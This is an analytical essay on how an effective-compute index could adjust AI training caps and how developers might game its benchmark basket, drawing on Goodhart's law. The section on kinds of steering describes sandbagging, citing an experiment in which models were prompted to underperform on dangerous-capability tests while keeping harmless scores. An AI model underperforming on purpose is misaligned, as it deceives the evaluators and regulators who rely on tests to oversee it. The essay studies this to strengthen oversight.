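# Gaming the task basket of an effective-compute index for AI training caps

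## How an effective-compute index would set a training cap

A training cap is a legal or treaty limit on how much computation a developer may use to train a single AI model. An effective-compute index is a statistic for adjusting such a cap as training methods improve, much as a price index is used to adjust pensions for inflation. There are already proposals for caps, large collections of test results, and published methods for estimating how much more capability a given amount of computation yields each year, but as of December 2026 nobody has combined them into a working index.

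Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed, and Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends keeping the two terms apart. Only the total matters for a cap, because a small cluster running for a year can use as many FLOP as a large one running for a week.

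According to Heim, regulators find that total attractive because a developer can calculate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design, and it is hard to reduce without weakening the model. The European Union's AI Act accordingly presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Crossing that threshold only triggers further duties, whereas a cap forbids a developer to train past it.

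A cap fixed at 10^25 FLOP permits a stronger model each year, because developers keep finding better model designs, training procedures and data that reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. (Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in the research organisation's newsletter, uses "software progress" instead, because much of the gain may come from the data.) Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett argues that the cap has to be lowered if a catastrophically dangerous model can ever be trained within it.

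### The arithmetic of an adjusted cap

To lower the cap by the right amount, somebody has to measure how far the compute requirement has fallen. That body, the index keeper, needs a fixed yardstick of capability. The obvious one is a task basket: a weighted set of benchmarks, meaning standard tests in mathematics, programming and the like, on which it compares models. It also needs a rule for when two models are equally capable. The simplest is capability equivalence, under which two models count as equal if they reach the same score on the basket. (Pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting held-out text, could serve as a yardstick without any tasks.)

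With those in place the rest is division. For a chosen score s, the efficiency multiplier at time t is

m(t) = compute needed in the base year to reach s ÷ compute needed at time t to reach s

A model's effective compute is its physical training compute scaled up by that multiplier:

effective compute = m(t) × physical training compute

A cap that holds effective compute constant has to shrink in physical terms by the same factor:

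adjusted cap = original cap ÷ m(t)

Suppose the law sets a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and in the base year a model needs all of that to reach a basket score of 60. A year later the index keeper finds, from honest test results, that about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is enough for a 60. The multiplier is then 3, and the new cap is 10^25 ÷ 3, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who trains at the new cap uses a third of the physical compute and gets the same 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. A second year of threefold gains raises the multiplier to 9 and lowers the cap to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The best legal model stays as strong as it was, provided the basket score tracks the abilities that worry the regulator. A developer who could hold the score down while those abilities rose would bias the index.

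Forecasters already distinguish physical from effective compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* converts a projection of "physical FLOP" into "effective FLOP" by adjusting for algorithmic progress. Effective compute is a counterfactual quantity, though the formulas don't make this obvious. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* borrows a definition of it as the increase in scale that would match a given performance "absent innovation". For a score that base-year models reached, the index keeper can look up the numerator. For a higher score, the keeper has to extrapolate from weaker models, because nobody trained a model that good with base-year methods. Epoch AI likewise notes that existing data do not show what a tenfold larger version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have achieved with the techniques of its day.

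The choice of s matters too. A single multiplier is enough only if better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and some evidence suggests they don't. Epoch AI discusses experiments comparing a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though that is far beyond the scale of these small experiments. An index keeper would have to state the capability level at which it measures, and would sensibly pick one near the cap.

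### Turning many benchmarks into one score

The results from a task basket have to be combined into one number. A plain average of test scores works poorly because strong models soon score near 100% on easy tests, weak models all score near zero on hard ones, and testers rarely run every model on every test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems by fitting all the available results at once. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates continuously and reports on a rescaled axis. That index is probably the closest existing equivalent to the basket half of an effective-compute index.

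Each model i gets one number for its ability, C_i. Each benchmark j gets two, a difficulty D_j and a slope α_j. The predicted score is

score(i, j) = σ(α_j × (C_i − D_j))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how fast the score climbs around that point. It is shallow for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions and steep for one whose questions are all about equally hard.

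Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, after excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They used a standard least-squares routine to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores together. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty increases by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are flattened to match. They therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

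On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. The formula converts those abilities to implied WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. The same gap in ability would produce a bigger gap in scores on a harder benchmark with the same slope, so the method can still separate strong models when they all score near the maximum on easy tests.

A single number per model predicts benchmark scores reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit). But some of Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. If so, two models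 of the same overall ability can have quite different strengths, and which one ranks higher depends on the tasks the index keeper chose for the basket.

Nobody assigns the benchmark weights in the default version of this method. A benchmark with results from more models has more influence on the fit, and Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. They suggest that users could curate the set or weight some benchmarks more heavily. The default is tolerable for a research index, but somebody would have to choose and defend the weights for an index that sets a legal limit.

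### Reading off the compute savings

An ability score becomes an efficiency multiplier through a second equation, which relates ability C to training compute F:

C = k × log F + q

Here k is the return to scale, the ability a developer gains by increasing compute with methods unchanged, and q is the quality of the methods. If q rises by Δq, a developer can reach the same ability as before with a log F that is lower by Δq ÷ k. The compute requirement therefore falls by a factor of exp(Δq ÷ k), which is the efficiency multiplier.

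It is hard to separate k from q because developers usually add compute and improve their methods at the same time. Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. They had enough data for three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, each with four models. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Holding k at that value, they calculated q for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Since exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given ability fell roughly sixfold each year. A 10^25 cap would drop to 1.7 × 10^24 in the first year.

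The estimate depends heavily on twelve models. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, modest differences in k between model families produce very large differences in the estimated gain. Using only LLaMA 2, with a k of 0.20, gives a fourfold gain per year, while using only LLaMA 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives a twentyfold gain. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

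They also excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another, usually larger model, because the other model's compute isn't counted in the distilled model's total. That makes sense for studying what compute does, but an index keeper would have to consider the exclusion more carefully, since distillation doesn't make a model under the cap any less capable.

### How fast the multiplier moves

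Published estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three from the low end. Epoch AI found that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed roughly fourfold a year, and Gundlach and others estimated about threefold a year from falling prices for open models.

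The high end comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how the least compute used to reach each of several capability levels fell over time. It fell by a factor of about 60 a year on one way of averaging the levels and 16 on the median. The post's overall expectation for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's newsletter piece falls in between, with its author's guess of 10 and an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

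| Source | Yearly multiplier | A 10^25 FLOP cap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 6.3 × 10^23 |

Between the extremes the new cap differs by a factor of twenty, after a single year and with nobody tampering.

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. The widely used threefold figure from Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Later estimates include some of the gains from post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Those gains can be large. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gave roughly a tenfold saving in compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

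MIRI's figure also measures catch-up, which is how soon someone can reach an existing level of capability with less compute. Distillation speeds up catch-up but does much less to advance the frontier. Catch-up is arguably the right quantity for a cap, because the regulator needs to know what anyone could build beneath the limit.

The estimates are also noisy, because developers often do not publish their training compute and a trend line for one capability level may rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 with similar performance and around five times less training compute. Projecting that one month over a year gives a rate of 5^12, or more than 200 million. More elaborate statistical methods avoid such absurd results but have their own problems. The newsletter's author concedes that one of their own papers treated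 all companies' methods as equally good at any given moment, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated as a result. The compute needed to reach a given capability level appears to fall several times over each year, but nobody can yet say with much confidence whether the factor is three or twenty.

### What exists so far

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a full draft treaty with an adjustable cap. Under the November 2025 text, states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP on models that predate the agreement. They would also require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP. The drafters deliberately set the top limit low to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3,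 which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

A technical body could change these thresholds, subject to a veto by any member of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. If delay would pose a security risk, the body's director-general could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. The body could also test models trained within the limits, and officials would consider the results when deciding whether to revise the thresholds. The draft has no formula, basket or multiplier for that decision. States would also restrict research into better algorithms, partly so that the thresholds stay effective for longer.

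If an index took over that job without the research restrictions, the cap would fall fast. A 10^24 FLOP cap would reach 10^22 in a little over four years at a threefold gain per year, or in two years at a tenfold gain. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week, and their draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. An accurate index could therefore lower the cap to a level that nobody could enforce. This is a weak argument against indexing, since a fixed cap would be failing anyway, but it limits how long an index could keep the scheme going by itself.

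The closest provision in existing law is a clause of the EU's AI Act, which Heim quotes. It directs the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary in light of technological developments, including "algorithmic improvements". This clause, too, leaves the adjustment to discretion and gives no formula.

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 forum post, proposed that the largest training runs should grow by no more than 58% a year, or 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten). Starting from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, this would allow 6.3 × 10^24 in 2026. The post also corrected for better algorithms. If an innovation divided the compute needed for a given score by some factor, the "effective training footprint" of any model that used it would rise by the same factor. One comment suggested instead limiting the yearly rise in average performance on a basket of leading benchmarks,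 and a reply compared this to how economists measure inflation. A commenter who admitted to not having thought about it much then proposed an effective-compute index in the strict sense, which would limit training compute directly and use the basket to adjust the limit.

Companies have also used effective compute in their own safety policies. In 2024, Heim thought it was best suited to that use, because developers have the models and data at hand and can use the measure to decide when a model is due for a safety review. The numbers behind such policies can have little support. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's policy put post-training gains at threefold a year, calling this an "informal estimate" and giving no reasoning.

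Heim advised regulators against using effective compute, at least for the time being. There was no agreed performance measure, research was sparse, outsiders had limited access to models, and publishing the figures could expose a company's algorithmic advances. Heim preferred a plain FLOP threshold that officials review regularly, and thought it should fall no faster than algorithms improve, since society may get better at coping with models of a given strength. But Heim allowed that a standard measure built on a basket of benchmarks might one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

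Heim also objects that testers can measure a model's effective compute only after training, so a developer could not know in advance whether a run would be legal under a cap on effective compute. This objection has less force against an index-adjusted cap, which is still a number of FLOP that a developer can compare with its plans before training. The testing is done beforehand on existing models, many of them from the same developers whose next training runs the cap will limit.

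## How steering away from the basket understates efficiency gains

Steering away from the basket means choosing training so that a model's basket scores lag behind its other abilities. An effective-compute index estimates how good training methods have become from the models that developers chose to build. If a developer uses better methods to improve abilities outside the basket, the index will show little change. The developer benefits because its cap is then higher than it would otherwise be.

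Suppose a developer finds a training method that produces a better model from the same amount of compute, and it can choose which tasks the model improves on. If it focuses on tasks outside the basket, the new model scores only slightly higher on the basket than the old one did. The index keeper looks for the least compute that still reaches the reference score s, and finds that this amount has dropped only slightly. The multiplier m(t) is therefore too low, and the cap falls too little.

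This is possible because a model that reaches s with 5 × 10^24 FLOP proves that 5 × 10^24 is enough, but not that less would fail. Measurement error aside, each reading is therefore a lower bound on the true multiplier, which is the one the best existing methods would give if somebody aimed them at the basket. An honest rival with equally good methods would reveal the true figure, if the keeper uses the lowest compute anyone has needed. Steering therefore does the most damage when the developer is well ahead, when several developers do it, or when the keeper averages over many models.

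### Two worked examples

In this example, the true efficiency gain is threefold a year, near the low end of the published estimates, and the measured gain is twofold. The original cap is 10^25 FLOP.

| Year | True multiplier | Intended cap (FLOP) | Measured multiplier | Actual cap (FLOP) | Effective compute at the actual cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^25 | 1 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
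| 2 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 8 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

After three years the cap should have fallen 27-fold but has fallen only 8-fold, so a developer who trains right up to it gets 3.4 times the effective compute the law intended. This multiple grows by half every year and reaches 7.6 after five years.

The keeper's own figures would not reveal the improvement, because all of it is in abilities that nobody is scoring. The keeper sets the cap at whatever compute the steered methods need to score 60 on the basket, so the best legal model still scores 60 each year, just as it would if the cap were working.

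A small shortfall in scores can make a threefold yearly efficiency gain look like a twofold one, because the multiplier is an exponential function of ability. In the equations that Ho and colleagues fitted, with a return to compute of 0.168, ability at fixed compute rises by 0.185 a year for a threefold gain and 0.116 for a twofold gain. The difference is about a fifteenth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Where models score around 50%, this lowers scores by less than two percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by about seven on one four times as steep.

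A developer needn't hold back the whole basket either. Suppose the basket has four equally weighted tasks, the keeper works out a multiplier for each, and the index is their geometric mean. (This is a natural choice, since averaging the ability gains and then converting the result to a multiplier amounts to the same thing.) Every true multiplier is 4, but the developer holds two of the tasks to 1.5. The index reads

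(4 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5)^(1/4) = 36^(1/4) ≈ 2.45

and the cap falls to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^24. At that cap a developer has 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute on the two tasks it left alone, and only 6.1 × 10^24 on the two it held back. Whether the cap is too loose in practice depends on which pair the dangerous abilities resemble. A keeper who worries about hacking and has filled half the basket with programming tasks is in trouble if the developer neglected the other half.

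Gaps of this size already exist between measures made in good faith. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forum post that collects estimates of AI progress, puts yearly efficiency gains at roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times for text prediction and two common exam-style benchmarks, but gives a best guess of 6.3 times for progress overall. If an index showed a gain of 2 times where other evidence suggested 3, its keeper would have no strong reason to suspect anyone of gaming it.

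### Larsen's argument against effective compute

Thomas Larsen, who writes on AI forecasting and policy, objected in a forum post about AI companies' early safety policies that growth in effective compute has no definite size until someone names a benchmark. For example, getting a model to reason step by step doesn't improve its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) but does improve its performance on many tasks, so the measured gain in effective compute can be zero or large depending on the benchmark.

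Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra reasoning training and more computation to think before answering. For a small amount of additional compute, the score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. If Larsen is right about perplexity, an index built on text prediction would have missed most of this improvement.

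Larsen adds that the size of the gain also depends on scale, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs showed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes from this that progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and be zero against another.

Larsen warns that a developer could make its model "perform poorly on the relevant benchmark" and then claim not to have increased effective compute, even if the model is clearly more capable across the board. That claim would postpone a round of safety tests under a company policy, but under an index-adjusted cap it would amount to claiming that methods hadn't improved, and the cap would stay where it was for everybody.

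The companies' definitions left room for this. OpenAI's early policy, as Larsen quotes it, called for tests after a twofold increase in effective compute but didn't define the term. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was more specific. It required a full assessment once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, which the company planned to track on "a weighted aggregation of datasets" relevant to dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science. This is effectively a task basket, though Anthropic described the method as an open research question. The policy also required an assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Anthropic measured those by the calendar because it had no metric for them, so a developer couldn't delay this second trigger by scoring badly on a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*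 (2026) sets one of its thresholds at a doubled rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", so someone still has to decide what goes into the aggregate.

Larsen would mostly drop effective compute and use benchmark scores directly, for instance by rerunning the full safety tests after every 5% gain on some simple benchmark. That would be clearer, but Larsen concedes that benchmarks are easier to game than FLOP.

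The keeper of an official index could avoid the ambiguity by publishing the base year, the reference score and the basket. The index would still depend on the basket, and publishing the basket would also tell developers which tasks count.

### Kinds of steering

The mildest way to steer away from the basket is to neglect it. Developers now spend heavily on data aimed at particular tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, including practice environments in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. A developer that buys no such data or environments for the basket tasks can expect its scores on them to lag, even if it does nothing else to lower them.

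Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much preparing models for a type of test can inflate, rather than understate, an apparent efficiency gain. They compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When every model received the same additional training on similar tasks, both differences shrank to about half a point. When only some of the older models received it, they outscored the rest by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The additional training used very little compute compared with pretraining.

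So most of the newer models' apparent advantage on these two tests came from preparation that a developer can easily supply or withhold. This makes the "true" multiplier harder to determine. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such preparation as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. But if base-year models had little of it and later models have a lot, even an index that nobody has gamed overstates the general improvement in methods, and a developer who stops preparing its models for the basket partly corrects the error. The keeper has to decide whether preparation counts as progress before calling a reading too low.

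A developer who leaves the relevant material out of the training data holds an ability back more than one who merely neglects the ability. A neglected ability still gains whatever general training provides, and leaving the material out removes some of that gain.

A developer can also keep a better method out of the models it submits until the measurement date has passed. *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a later post by Larsen, uses the term "algorithmic overhang" for the gap between what companies can train and what they have trained. The error from this kind of delay doesn't grow, unlike the error in the threefold-versus-twofold example. If methods improve threefold a year and always reach the tested models a year late, the cap is three times too high every year.

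Finally, a developer can make a model deliberately underperform on the test itself, which is called sandbagging. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, lists avoiding safety regulation as one reason a developer might do this. The review cites an experiment in which researchers prompted models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models kept up their performance on harmless ones. A sandbagging model still has the ability, so a more persistent tester might bring it out, but better prompting will help much less if the developer never trained the ability.

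### Specialisation and ageing

A firm may also do each of these things for innocent reasons. It may neglect a task because nobody pays for it, filter its data for safety, or hold back a new method until it has finished checking it. It may submit a model that scores badly in biology because it trained the model to refuse risky questions. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with refusals by requiring tests on versions of the model without the safety training that could obscure its abilities.

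Specialisation is already common, as the uneven scores of Claude and Gemini models showed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a September 2026 finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and led on mathematics benchmarks, but not on software engineering. A basket of mathematics problems would therefore make OpenAI's methods look more efficient than a basket of programming tasks would. No training cap depends on this specialisation, so it cannot be an attempt to win a higher cap.

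A basket can also age without any steering. Ho and colleagues note that models outgrow most benchmarks within years or even months. Tasks also lose relevance as developers turn to kinds of work that nobody tested in the base year. Ageing should hold down every developer's readings at about the same time, while steering by one developer should open a gap between its scores and its rivals'. Comparing developers can therefore help distinguish steering from ageing, but it fails if the whole industry steers together. It also can't distinguish a developer that is steering from one that is specialised.

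Even good access to a company may not show whether its scores understate its efficiency gains. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff of METR, an AI evaluation group, examined internal data over eleven weeks. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, they estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.4 times as fast with models from all developers included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.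 Neither explanation requires manipulation, and an index keeper would face the same uncertainty with a legal limit depending on the answer.

### Two hard cases

A firm might move most of its training effort into agentic coding because customers pay for models that write and run software over many steps. The basket consists mainly of science and mathematics exams, so the firm's gains on it might slow to twofold a year while its coding improves much faster.

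This firm is steering if the term covers any training that makes basket scores lag, but not if it covers only training chosen to make them lag. The second definition is closer to what people mean by gaming, and it suggests testing whether the firm would have trained differently if its cap didn't depend on the basket. A firm that was only following its customers would have trained the same way. Outsiders can't observe the answer, and the firm itself may not have a clear one, because it may have gone into coding for the money and also been glad about the low reading.

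In the other case, biology is one of the basket's tasks, and a firm removes hazardous biology from its training data so that its models can't help anyone build a weapon. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this sort of filtering with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests of biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects.

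If one task in the four-task basket suffered a loss of that size, its multiplier would be 4 ÷ 7,000 while the other three stayed at 4, and the geometric mean would be about 0.44. The index would then show that methods had got worse, and the cap would rise to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The 7,000 comes from small models and text prediction, so a real basket would probably move by a different amount. A basket that tested only ordinary biology might hardly move, since Rathi and Radford's models kept their ability in that subject. But a basket designed to track dangerous abilities would presumably test something close to what the firm had removed.

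This firm is not gaming the index, and its model really is less dangerous in the filtered area. But the reading is still wrong for a cap, because the cap applies to every developer, including those that don't filter. One firm's filtering doesn't change how much compute the others would need to reach the same level in biology. The keeper could measure biology using only unfiltered models, if enough recent ones exist.

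### Whether intent should matter

In both cases the cap ends up too high by an amount that doesn't depend on the firm's motives, which is a good reason to leave intent out of the measurement. A keeper who corrected only for proven gaming would have to prove intent before publishing a number, and would leave the coding firm's error in place.

A firm's motives do help predict the error. A firm that follows its customers may drift away from the basket one year and back towards it the next, and it has no reason to react when the keeper adds a task. But a firm that wants a low reading steers away from the basket every year and will adapt to the new task. So even if the keeper doesn't know which firms want a low reading, it can't assume that their errors will average out.

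Intent also matters for penalties. Fining every developer whose basket scores lag would punish the firm that filtered out hazardous biology, and would push others to train for tasks they have no use for. Sandbagging is a better target because it misleads the tester.

The keeper of the index can challenge a low reading without accusing anyone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is about what the evidence supports, so it doesn't depend on the company's motives.

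## Goodhart's law and what makes a basket easy to game

Central bankers ran into a version of the index keeper's problem in the early 1970s. They wanted to control inflation but could only influence it indirectly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures that central banks had targeted.

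At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account of the phrase, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) offers a version that suits an index fairly well, saying that a statistic that is accurate when people only observe it becomes inaccurate when they use it for control. The magazine joked that Britain's preferred measure of money would become reliable again because its official target was now too silly for anyone to follow.

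According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the problem was first noticed by Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. Both things happened in a teaching experiment in Texarkana around 1970. Contractors who were paid for pupils' test gains taught pupils the answers to specific test questions, so the scores stopped measuring education and pupils spent lesson time memorising answers.

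The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart described a relationship between two statistics, which can break down without anybody cheating. Campbell also worried about the activity behind the statistic, so under his law an index would change what developers build as well as what the keeper reads. Strathern's version is the broadest, and it drops Goodhart's "tend to". Taken literally, it fits an effective-compute index badly because no developer would aim for a particular basket score, whereas Goodhart's "pressure" can be in either direction.

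Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target want to show that they are meeting it, and may tolerate manipulation that helps them claim success. If an index keeper's readings show the best legal model scoring 60 every year, the keeper can report success and has little reason to look for abilities that the basket doesn't test.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to confuse. Manheim and Garrabrant note that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, can only see a proxy for it, and selects whatever scores highly on the proxy. For an index, the proxy is the efficiency gain on the basket, and the goal is to know the gain in the abilities that worry the regulator.

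Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, the option with the highest score will tend to be one whose noise raised its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone.

An index keeper does this kind of picking when it looks for the least compute that anyone has needed to reach the reference score. Suppose ten developers train equally large models with equally good methods, and the test error has a standard deviation of 0.05 on Ho and colleagues' ability scale, about a twentieth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On average, the luckiest of the ten will score about 0.077 too high, and the keeper would read that as a 1.6-fold reduction in the compute needed. This makes the cap too low, which is the opposite of what a steering developer wants. The error cancels if the base-year figure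 also came from the luckiest of ten, but with three models in the base year and thirty now, about a 1.4-fold error would remain.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the top scores. How well discounting works depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do only mild harm, but that errors with a thick enough tail make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores. If the basket's questions leaked into one developer's training data, the error would be rare and very large, and the model recorded as reaching a score of 60 with the least training compute might be the one that had seen the answers.

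Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes cases outside the range in which anybody checked how the measure relates to the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. A working index would cause this problem by lowering the cap. In the base year, a model that scores 60 takes 10^25 FLOP to train, and the basket's designers can check what else such a model can do. After three years of threefold annual efficiency gains, a model can score 60 with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps by learning from a bigger model's outputs and reasoning at length. Nobody will have checked whether this model is as good at hacking as the earlier one. It might be better or worse, so the direction of the error is hard to guess.

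In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship it relied on. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. The model may be entirely correct at first, but the planner builds so many windmills that they change the wind.

They also describe a version in which two things go together only because they share a cause, so a regulator who holds that cause constant removes the link. This applies directly to a training cap, since basket scores and dangerous abilities go together partly because larger training runs raise both. Once a cap holds every leading model to the same compute, any remaining link depends on how each developer chose its data and post-training. A basket that tracked hacking ability well across models of very different sizes could therefore track it badly across models at the cap. This is an inference from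 theory, and nobody can test it properly until a cap exists.

Noise, extrapolation and the cap's own effects would distort the readings even if no developer knew about the index. Adversarial Goodhart, the remaining variant, requires someone who knows the rule and gains by defeating it. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the cobra effect, named after a possibly invented story in which British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In their formal version, the agent finds and changes a cause of the measure that the regulator had treated as constant.

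For a basket of exams, that cause could be how much a developer prepares its models for the type of question on the test. If base-year developers all prepared about equally, the keeper has no reason to track preparation. A developer could then cut back on preparation and lower its scores a lot, as the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest. A developer can also exploit the noise if the keeper relies on the best of many results, because submitting one model instead of ten reduces the chance of a lucky high score.

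### Holding a measure down

Under an index-adjusted cap, a developer games the measure by keeping it from rising as real ability rises, whereas in the usual examples of Goodhart's law the measure rises while what it is meant to track stays the same or gets worse.

This is less familiar but it does have precedents. In American remedial education in the 1970s there were rumours of staff giving the initial test in a way that kept scores low, so that pupils would seem to have gained more by the end. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, repeats an account of division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if earnings beat the previous year's. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and by prepaying for services, and prepaying makes a good year look less good. (Holding back because good performance tightens the next target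 is known as the ratchet effect, which Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, analyse together with flawed measures.)

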